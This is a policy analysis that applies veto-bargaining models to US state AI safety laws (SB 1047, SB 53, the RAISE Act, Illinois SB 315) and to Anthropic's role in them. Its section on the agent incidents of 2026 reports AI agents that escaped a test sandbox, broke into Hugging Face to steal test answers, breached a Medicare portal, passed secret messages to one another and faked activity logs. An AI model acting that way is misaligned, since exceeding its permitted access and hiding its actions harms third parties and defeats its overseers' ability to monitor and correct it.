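*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) developed the model to explain local school budgets. A school board, the "agenda setter", proposes a budget, and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending falls back to an amount that the law fixes in advance. The board wants to spend as much as it can. Voters cannot propose a budget, so they will accept one well above what they would have chosen, as long as they prefer it to the fallback. A lower fallback lets the board win approval for a larger budget. In Oregon, the fallback was based on each district's 1916 spending, plus 6 per cent a year. Of two otherwise identical districts, the one that spent less in 1916 should have approved at least as large a budget in the 1970s as the other, if both fallbacks were below what voters wanted.

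With an AI bill, the legislature makes an offer and the governor accepts or rejects it. Suppose strictness runs from 0, meaning no law, to 10. The governor's ideal is g, and a law that is too strict is as bad for the governor as one that is too weak by the same amount. No law is g points from the ideal, and a bill at b, stricter than the ideal, is b − g points from it. The governor signs if b − g is no greater than g, so the strictest bill that can become law is at 2g.

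The governor's ideal law reflects politics as well as conviction. A governor who expects every AI company in the state to campaign against a law will want a milder one. An endorsement can also show the governor that at least one company thinks it can comply. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) models a vetoer who is unsure of the right policy and learns more before deciding. If the vetoer's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from the ideal, the strictest bill the vetoer will accept is twice the average of what the ideal might be.

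The table applies the rule to four situations, with invented numbers. It assumes that the legislature wants the strictest law it can get.

| Situation, with no law yet in force | Governor's ideal | Strictest bill the governor signs | Resulting law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole industry opposes the bill | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One large developer supports it without conditions | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| The developer supports nothing stricter than 3 | 2, if the developer supports the bill | 4, if the developer supports the bill | 3 |
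| Public alarm about AI has grown | 4 | 8 | 8 |

In the third row, the company demands a bill at 3 in return for its support. If legislators send the governor a bill at 4, the company withdraws its support, the governor's ideal drops back to 1 and the bill fails. Legislators settle for 3, one point stricter than they could have got without the company. The company's net effect is therefore +1, even though it demanded a weaker bill than the governor would have signed with its unconditional support. If the company demanded a bill at 1, legislators would do better to ignore it and pass a bill at 2.

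People can therefore agree about what a company did and still disagree about whether it helped. The company's defenders compare the law with the 2 that would have passed without the company's involvement. Critics compare it with the 4 that the company's unconditional support would have made possible, or with a first draft that might have been an 8 but had no chance of passing.

The last row shows the risk of settling early. If public alarm would have moved the governor's ideal to 4 anyway, legislators who waited could have passed a bill at 8. A law at 4 falls four points short of that, and a law at 3 falls five short. Legislators can try to make up the difference with a second bill, but the governor will compare it with the law already in force. If that law is at s, the limit falls from 2g to 2g − s. After a law at 3, a second bill can reach 5, but after a law at 4 nothing stricter can pass,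 because the law already matches the governor's ideal. Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that as the status quo rises towards what the deciding voter wants, the most that can pass stays the same or falls.

This is a loss only if the alarm comes, and people have the benefit of the early law until then.

The problem with the simple model is that it predicts no vetoes, because a sponsor who knows the governor's limit never sends a bill above it. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) studies a proposer who doesn't know the limit. Suppose a senator thinks the governor's ideal strictness is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The governor will certainly sign a bill at 2. A bill at 6 has an even chance of being signed, so its average strictness is 3, counting a veto as 0. A senator who cares only about the average will send the bill at 6, and the governor will veto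 it half the time.

### SB 1047 and its amendments

Scott Wiener's SB 1047 began with strong requirements. The March 2024 version required developers of powerful models, and the companies that sell them computing power, to put safeguards in place against critical harms, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The bill also created a state body to oversee the development of such models.

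By July, the bill required each developer to write a safety protocol that, if followed, would give "reasonable assurance" that its model did not pose an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The protocol had to describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them and state when the developer would shut the model down completely. The Attorney General could sue over a breach before anyone was hurt, and a court could order the developer to shut a model down or delete its weights. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance on the rules.

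In its "support if amended" letter that month, Anthropic proposed replacing "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Companies would choose their own safety measures, and the state would hold them responsible if their models caused a catastrophe. When deciding liability, a court could consider the quality of the company's safety protocol. Anthropic also proposed dropping the Frontier Model Division, removing cloud providers' duty to check who their customers were, and narrowing the whistleblower rules. It argued that researchers were still working out which safety measures were best, so a state agency might lock in the wrong ones.

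The proposal would have removed the main means of stopping a careless developer before a disaster. It relied instead on liability, which deters least when a catastrophe would cost more than the developer could pay. If serious misuse came as soon as Anthropic itself estimated it might, courts would also have had little time to make companies more careful through smaller cases.

On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, told Wiener in a letter that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken the United States' lead in technology. Five days later, four professors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, wrote in support of the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), they pointed out that it contained no licensing system and did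 not make companies ask an agency's permission to train a model, and they called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

In mid-August, the Assembly cut the bill further. It dropped the planned Frontier Model Division and narrowed the Attorney General's power to act before harm occurred. Some of the division's powers went to California's Government Operations Agency, which would set binding requirements for private auditors. On 21 August, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had suggested.

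THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* goes through that letter point by point. Amodei thought that requiring every covered company to adopt some safety protocol and be honest about it was a major improvement "with very little downside". He also liked the link between a company's protocol and its liability, because it would give companies a reason to invest in safety science. But he worried that the agency's rules might divert the audits from the bill's core safety purposes, and that the Attorney General could still seek a court order before any harm had happened. Legislators had also kept the customer checks, the short deadlines for reporting incidents and the broad whistleblower protections, burdens that Amodei thought were probably manageable if the state was sensible about them.

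The concessions won over almost nobody else. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the changes in a letter to the Assembly's speaker but still saw "substantial problems" in how the bill worked. OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz stayed opposed. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, objected that the bill required developers to be able to shut a model down but didn't explain how anyone could do that once the public had downloaded it. Meta complained that the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development, ThePrint reported. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, did endorse the bill.

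The legislature passed the amended bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A single scale of strictness can't represent this objection, because it concerns which models the bill targeted. However, a governor who had decided on a veto because of industry opposition might also give a reason of this kind.

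A governor can also gain by vetoing a bill he prefers to no law, if he expects a milder one later. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022), the proposer makes a new proposal after every rejection, and the status quo continues until the two sides agree. Suppose the governor's ideal policy is at 2, this year's bill is at 3 and next year's will be at 2. Compared with no law, the bill at 3 is worth one point a year to him and the bill at 2 is worth two. Over four years, signing now gives him four points, while a veto gives him nothing in the first year and six points over the next three.

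### Did Anthropic help or hurt SB 1047?

In December 2026 Amodei said that SB 1047 had no chance of passing unless a big company became neutral. By his account, meeting Anthropic's requests was what it took to get one large developer out of the opposition, as in the third row of the table.

Amodei's account is hard to reconcile with the record if "passing" means getting through the legislature. The state Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, two months before Anthropic's first letter, though the Assembly might have been harder to persuade because opposition grew over the summer. His account makes more sense if he meant that Newsom would never sign a bill that every large developer opposed. But Newsom vetoed the bill even after Anthropic had stopped asking for changes and Musk had endorsed it, so one big company's neutrality was not enough. It may still have been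 necessary, though the veto is not evidence of that.

Critics complain that the amendments weakened the bill and that Anthropic's support for the weakened version was lukewarm. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critique of the company on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses it of systematically trying to weaken or kill strong safety regulation, including SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. The company's own words are good evidence that its support was lukewarm. Amodei wrote to Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs and added that Anthropic was "not certain of this". A year later he told KQED that "we had mixed feelings about it." A governor looking for a reason to veto the bill could have found one in that letter. If even the developer most worried about catastrophe thought the bill only slightly better than nothing, he could reasonably wait for a better one.

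The two complaints are worse together than separately. Suppose a firm endorsement would have moved the governor's ideal from 1 to 2, but a hesitant letter moved it only to 1.5, which put his limit at 3. If the amendments brought the bill down from 8 to 4, Anthropic got its concessions, but the governor vetoed a bill he would have signed after a firm endorsement. Under the same assumptions, backing the original text, as some critics wanted, would also have failed, because no letter from Anthropic could have persuaded him to sign a bill at 8.

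Nobody knows the real numbers, and Newsom may have made up his mind for other reasons. The criticism of the August letter is still more persuasive than the criticism of the July one. By late August the text was almost final and Anthropic had got about half of what it wanted. It could no longer lose a concession by clearly endorsing the bill, and an endorsement could only have made the veto more awkward. If Anthropic was unsure whether the bill would do good, its hesitation was honest, but then Amodei can't take much credit for trying to get the bill passed.

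### How SB 53 got narrower

After the veto, Newsom convened the expert working group whose report called for disclosure and incident reporting. This also helped Wiener, who could now learn what the governor might accept without risking another veto. Kartik and colleagues find in theoretical work that when a veto is a serious risk, a proposer may do best to offer the vetoer a menu of every policy between the status quo and the proposer's own ideal. The vetoer then often gets exactly what she wants, and the proposer loses most of the advantage of making the offer. Letting the governor's experts define the next bill had much the same effect, though California had no formal menu.

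On 9 July 2025 Scott Wiener's office announced that he was expanding SB 53 to follow the group's report, which had recommended "trust, but verify". eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports that Wiener said the new bill moved away from liability and towards transparency. Anthropic had wanted to build on the liability part of the 2024 bill, so SB 53 was weaker on liability than the company's own proposal of a year earlier. This suggests that Anthropic's demands were not the only limit on what Wiener could get, and perhaps not the main one.

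At first the bill got stronger in committee. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added requirements that developers disclose when a model exceeds a threshold for dangerous capabilities, and whether they could still shut down a model under their control in an emergency. It also exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue from the definition of a large developer. It passed the bill 10 to 0, after the Judiciary Committee had passed it 12 to 0.

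Over the rest of the summer, legislators narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", in the words of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Its September analysis lists the changes, of which these are the most important:

| Subject | Earlier version | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
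| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries to a state office |
| Changing which developers the law covers | Attorney General could do so by regulation | A state department advises the legislature |
| Some categories of safety incident | Counted even without harm | Count only if harm results |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
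| City and county rules on frontier models | Allowed | Barred |

Legislators also exempted false statements about risk that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. The September analysis no longer lists a developer's duty to disclose whether it can shut down its model.

Every change in the table came before Anthropic's endorsement. The final text was in print by Friday 5 September, and the company endorsed it on Monday 8 September. Anthropic therefore backed the weakened bill knowing that the audits had been removed and that the largest fine had fallen by 90 per cent.

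The order of events is weaker evidence of who asked for the cuts. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the tech industry. All the opponents on the committee's list were trade groups. At least one cut went against what Anthropic said it wanted. In its endorsement, Anthropic asked that regulators be able to update the rules as the technology changed, shortly after legislators had taken a power of that kind away from the Attorney General.

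The whistleblower cuts are more awkward for Anthropic. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who qualified for protection. Anthropic had complained in 2024 that SB 1047's whistleblower rules were too broad and open to abuse. The amendments moved SB 53 in a direction the company had favoured, though that doesn't show it asked for them.

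It is also unclear whether the cuts were necessary. Two committees had approved the stronger bill with no votes against it, so those legislators didn't need persuading. Newsom may have needed persuading, since he had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, and floor votes can be harder to win than committee votes. But Wiener may also have conceded more than he had to, because a sponsor who has just lost a bill to a veto has good reason to ask for less than the governor would accept. Outsiders then can't tell how much stricter a bill the governor would have signed.

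Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener was grateful for Anthropic's support and told KQED that the company had been a "courageous and steadfast champion" of safe innovation.

### The RAISE Act and the California template

New York's bill initially differed from California's. Both houses of the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a month before Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill. The RAISE Act applied to developers that spent more than $100 million on training, and it barred them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban made the bill a binding safety rule, even though each company would write its own safety plan. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

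Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who led its policy work, publicly criticised the bill that month. He found its key definitions, including that of a "safety incident", too broad or unclear. He thought 72 hours was too short a deadline for reporting an incident, and expected companies to bury important reports under trivial ones. He objected that the state might act before a company had a chance to correct a flaw in its safety plan. He also warned that multi-million-dollar fines for "minor, technical violations" were a real risk to smaller companies. Clark wanted state bills to stick to transparency, and preferred a single national rule.

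Alex Bores, the bill's author, replied that parts of this were misleading. He argued that companies that spend $100 million on training are few and rich, and that courts usually reserve the largest fines for severe violations. The 72-hour deadline matched the one for reporting cyberattacks in the financial industry, and a short first report would satisfy it. He thought a right to correct violations before any penalty would make the law practically ineffective.

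Bores's argument about small companies was stronger than Clark's. Clark's phrase would have made most readers think of ordinary startups, which the bill did not cover, although a startup could in principle raise $100 million for training before it had much revenue. Clark's worry about over-reporting was more reasonable, because a state office that receives hundreds of trivial reports may miss a serious one.

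Six months later, in December 2025, Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that legislators would amend it early the next year. New York governors can use such agreements to demand changes without a formal veto. The agreed amendments removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, cut the fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and replaced the test based on training costs with SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million. They kept the 72-hour deadline that Clark had disliked and added an oversight office, which California's law lacks, in the state's Department of Financial Services.

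SB 53 thus served as the template for New York's final law, though not for the bill its legislators first passed. Hochul presented the result as building on California's framework. Under the veto model, one possible reason California's law weakened New York's is that SB 53 required large developers to publish safety frameworks whatever New York did, so New Yorkers already had some of the benefit of a law. If the governor's ideal was 3, she would have signed a bill up to 6 when nothing was in force anywhere. With California's law already providing the equivalent of 2, her limit would have fallen to 4. Industry pressure and the wish for matching rules could also explain the outcome, so New York's experience illustrates the mechanism but does not prove it.

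Anthropic helped the RAISE Act less than it helped SB 53. It criticised the stricter version in June and supported the milder one in December. This is consistent with Clark's stated preference for transparency rules, and also with the critics' claim that Anthropic opposed state rules in 2025 that went much beyond disclosure. Legislators who wanted a binding rule that year could not count on Anthropic's support, even though it talked about catastrophic risk more than any other developer.

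### Campaign money on both sides

By the time Hochul signed, AI companies and investors were also spending money to influence who would write the next bills. Leading the Future, the political committee that targeted Bores, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its model was Fairshake, a committee that the cryptocurrency industry had used to support friendly candidates and attack critics. Meta set up two committees, one for California and one for other states, and promised tens of millions of dollars to each.

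In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates of both parties who want AI safeguards. The donation was at most a fifth of what Leading the Future had started with, but twenty times the largest fine for a single violation of SB 53. It is therefore better evidence that Anthropic wanted regulation than the company's endorsement of SB 53, which had cost it little. It is weaker evidence about how strict a law Anthropic wanted, since candidates who favour "safeguards" may support anything from published safety plans to a government power to block releases.

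In the model's terms, campaign money can change the ideal of everyone who has to approve a bill, even in states where no company has yet written a letter. The $20 million also makes Anthropic harder to ignore when it brings legislators its own draft, whether that draft is stronger or weaker than what they would have written.

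## What the transparency laws have delivered so far

By December 2026, California's SB 53 had been in force for eleven months. Nearly all the evidence about transparency laws comes from California, since Illinois's law does not start until January 2027. In the worked calculation, a company's choice depended partly on whether such a law brings 1 unit of benefit a year or only 0.2. The size of the benefit depends on how much the law has added to what companies were already doing.

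### Safety frameworks before and after the law

Anthropic published its compliance framework on 19 December 2025, before any other major developer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework describes how the company evaluates and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control, and how it would respond to an incident. Anthropic had had a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk since 2023, so little of this was new in kind. California's Office of Emergency Services says on its reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

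If so, the law should have made the most difference to the less careful companies. It is hard to tell whether it has, partly because outsiders can't be sure which companies it covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named OpenAI and xAI as the only developers publicly known to have passed the computing threshold by 26 January 2026. Only OpenAI was also known to have enough revenue for the main duties to apply. Anthropic had either passed the threshold without the public knowing or published its framework before it had to. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said it was still "unclear" whether anyone was complying with SB 53, Mission Local reported.

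SB 53 has not stopped companies from weakening their promises. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law may have made companies more open about such changes, but nobody appears to have checked by comparing each company's framework before and after the law took effect and examining its published reasons for every change.

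### The first alleged breach

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The framework called for special safeguards to keep such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If true, this could violate SB 53, whereas before 2026 it would only have broken OpenAI's own promise.

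OpenAI replied that the model needed the safeguards only if it could also work independently over long periods, which the company believed it could not. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

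SB 53 gave OpenAI a reason to answer the complaint in detail, and it gives other companies a reason to rewrite a framework before departing from it. But OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and ran the tests. To win a case, the Attorney General would have to prove that the company broke an arguably ambiguous sentence, using evidence that the company mostly holds. Dickens worried that companies would write frameworks that commit them to nothing, and a sentence that a company can reinterpret after a release comes close to that.

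The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. By early December there was no public record of a fine, lawsuit or settlement under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta was at least adding staff expertise. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that in February he was building an AI accountability programme. The xAI investigation concerned sexualised images, which SB 53 does not cover.

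The law also gives the state no systematic way to check compliance, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out. The Attorney General must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and his own suspicions. The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's risk rating.

### The agent incidents of 2026

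On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own models, one of them unreleased. The company had been testing how well the models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

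Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, asked whether any state law required OpenAI to report the break-in. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Three require actual harm of kinds the break-in had not caused, which left only the fourth, for deception that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in arguably counted as deception outside a test designed to provoke it, but that the catastrophic-risk condition would be the hardest to satisfy. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That goes too far, because the exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack.

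On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The case for requiring one has since become stronger, and a lawyer could now make a respectable argument that the fourth category applied. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also said that month that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own.

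This illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection. A developer has to decide whether an incident shows deception and greater catastrophic risk before reporting it, although officials need the report to judge that. Before the 2025 cuts, the bill would have required reports of some incidents that hurt nobody.

A report in July would probably have made little difference. OpenAI's staff connected the attack to their own testing on the weekend of 18 July and told Hugging Face on 20 July, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. With 15 days to report, OpenAI would have had until about 2 August, well after it had told the public. Arnold and Llerena note that the report has to include little more than a date and a brief summary.

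An earlier report to the state could have been more useful. An OpenAI technical report describes agents communicating through Artifactory, a tool for storing software packages, as early as May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A duty to report those signals could have alerted the state weeks before the attack. The Office of Emergency Services could have asked questions but not done much else by itself, since it has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, according to LawAI.

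Fortune later reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and Information Age reported that Australia's government did not learn of it until September. SB 53 would not have helped the Australians, because it requires developers to report incidents to California, not to the victims. The breach also appears to have caused none of the physical or catastrophic harm that the law's first three categories of reportable incident require.

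| Incident | How it came to light | Did SB 53 require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents exchange messages inside its systems, from May | OpenAI staff described it at the Black Hat security conference in August, before the company's technical report | Arguable, under the deception category |
| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal, June | Australia's government found out in September | Probably not, unless the agent deceived OpenAI |
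| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI then identified its own models | A state official said no |
| Claude models enter outside systems during tests, four cases | Anthropic searched its records after the Hugging Face attack | No, according to Mission Local |

There is no public record that a developer filed a state report on any of these incidents. Because the filings are confidential, a report could have been filed without the public knowing.

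Anthropic's cases reveal another weakness in the reporting rule, which gives a company 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases that it had found by searching about 141,000 of its models' transcripts. That search missed a fourth case, from January 2026, which the company found only in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Even if the January incident had been reportable, the 15 days would have started about seven months after it happened, and a company that never searched its transcripts would not have had to report it at all.

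The attack did lead to official investigations. Bonta announced one, and fifteen states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Pennsylvania is not among the three states with a frontier AI law, so its attorney general evidently didn't need one to join the demand.

### Who can report a danger from inside

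An OpenAI engineer who noticed the agents' messages in May could have told the state about them, but it is unclear whether SB 53 would have protected the engineer's job.

Early drafts of the bill protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Winshell, investigating for the San Francisco Public Press, found that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited the new protection to employees with risk-related duties. Contractors, who often outnumber employees in the industry, lost it. Encode's Sunny Gandhi told him that companies had worried about trade secrets and bad publicity. Wiener's office would not name the people or organisations involved in the amendments, but it acknowledged talks with the trade group TechNet and "technical assistance" from Anthropic. This doesn't establish that either organisation asked for the whistleblower cuts.

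A table in Winshell's article wrongly lists AI workers under SB 53 as unprotected until harm occurs. LawAI shows that the act protects safety staff who report a danger beforehand, provided they have reasonable cause to believe that it comes from a catastrophic risk. They don't have to prove that the catastrophe would have happened. California's general labour law also protects every employee who reports a suspected breach of SB 53, such as a false statement about a framework or a failure to report an incident. This may be the act's most useful addition for whistleblowers, because any employee can now safely report a company for breaching its own safety plan.

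LawAI still finds serious gaps in the act's whistleblower protections. The act doesn't protect the contractors whom companies often hire to probe models for dangerous behaviour. A danger that might kill 49 people falls below the threshold for catastrophic risk. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can also sue. According to Winshell, the federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect both employees and contractors who report any safety hazard.

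If the messages in May were not a reportable incident, OpenAI broke no law by keeping quiet, and an ordinary engineer had no breach of SB 53 to report. A member of the safety team would have needed reasonable cause to fear more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from agents that had so far only exchanged messages. After the break-in, the engineer would have had a stronger legal basis for reporting, because hacking another company may be a crime and the general labour law covers reports of suspected crimes.

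### What METR learned from unpublished evidence

Some outsiders have seen more than the public has. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), in which it argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on that version. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

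They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", the possibility that a model is pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A legislator who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

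METR found a similar problem in November, when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the internal version was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

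In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, especially for a company that wants AI development to slow down, but the redactions mean that readers have to take METR's word for much of the assessment.

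Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several uncomfortable disclosures in the public report, including a case in which unrestricted agents ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion both times, but the unpublished evidence mattered because it lowered METR's confidence in the company's safeguards and warning system, which Anthropic will have to rely on more as its models become more capable.

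Because SB 53 doesn't require outside assessment, METR gets only the access a company grants. OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood investigation to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had responded.

### The yearly benefit of a weak law

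On the public evidence, SB 53's first year was worth closer to 0.2 than to 1. The act made companies' safety plans enforceable, gave employees a protected way to report breaches of them, and gave the Midas Project grounds for a legal complaint. But it has led to no known penalty, and none of the major incidents of 2026 is known to have come to light because of it. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough", in remarks quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation.

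Over ten years, a weak law worth 1 unit a year is the better choice if it leaves the yearly chance of a strong law above about 14 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent assumed without it. If the weak law is worth only 0.2 units a year, the chance must stay above about 19 per cent, so backing it makes sense only if doing so hardly reduces the chance of a strong law, or increases it.

The benefit could grow as officials gain experience. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) treats important decisions about how to apply SB 53 as still open, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the paper, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which should help with Dickinson and Frazier's worry that nobody there can evaluate what companies send in.

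The state and the companies already hold most of the records that would give a better estimate:

- The dates and contents of any incident reports would show whether developers told the state about problems before they told the public.
- OpenAI's confidential summaries of risk from internal use would show whether it mentioned the agents' behaviour in May or June.
- Any Attorney General's file on GPT-5.3-Codex would show whether the state can enforce a framework whose wording the company disputes.
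- Successive versions of each framework would show whether companies kept commitments that they would otherwise have dropped.

The state's first annual summaries, due in 2027, may contain little more than totals, but even a total could be informative. If the total for 2026 is zero, the state learned of no incidents through the reporting requirement in a year when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more than twenty themselves.

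## Whether a weak first law leads to stronger ones

SB 53 achieved little in its first year, so the case for having backed it depends largely on what it leads to. A weak first law can make stronger ones more likely. It gives a state office some experience of dealing with AI companies, gives other legislatures a text to copy, and lets a governor who feared that companies would leave see that they didn't. But it can also weaken the demand for further action, which Dickens worries about as fatigue, and become the most that companies will accept anywhere. The states have provided some evidence of both effects since September 2025.

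### Stricter bills in three states

The Illinois legislature adopted SB 315 on 29 May 2026, eight months after Newsom signed California's SB 53, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026).

The main addition is the annual audit. According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports any material departure from the act and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An auditor with that access could have helped settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, but could not have helped judge whether OpenAI's framework was strict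 enough.

SB 315 also shortens the deadline for reporting a safety incident to 72 hours and raises the maximum fine for repeat violations to $3 million. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts the 72 hours once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if it isn't certain. Large developers must also register with the state and pay fees that cover the cost of administering the law.

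California, New York and Illinois all let a developer comply with an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois accepts only a federal standard that also requires audits. Illinois is behind California in one respect, because its law doesn't require large developers to have a safety framework until 2028.

A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require large developers to have independent evaluators assess their models for catastrophic risks every four months, whereas the Illinois auditors check compliance. The Information reports that Anthropic split from Google and OpenAI over the proposal. Anthropic presumably supported it, since in June it had called for mandatory outside testing. OpenAI, which had supported the Illinois audits, may be more willing to let outsiders check whether it follows its own rules than to let them judge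 its models, or it may think that three evaluations a year are too many.

In California, Newsom moved some way towards the kind of rules he had vetoed in 2024. By mid-September 2026 he had signed two bills on independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). Neither requires developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 lets the state approve auditors whom companies may use voluntarily, and AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems to register from 2029 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

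In an executive order on 18 September, Newsom told state agencies to put these laws into practice faster and to recommend by 16 November what the state should do about mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting. The order put no new duties on developers, but it set the governor's own agencies to work on the contents of the next bill.

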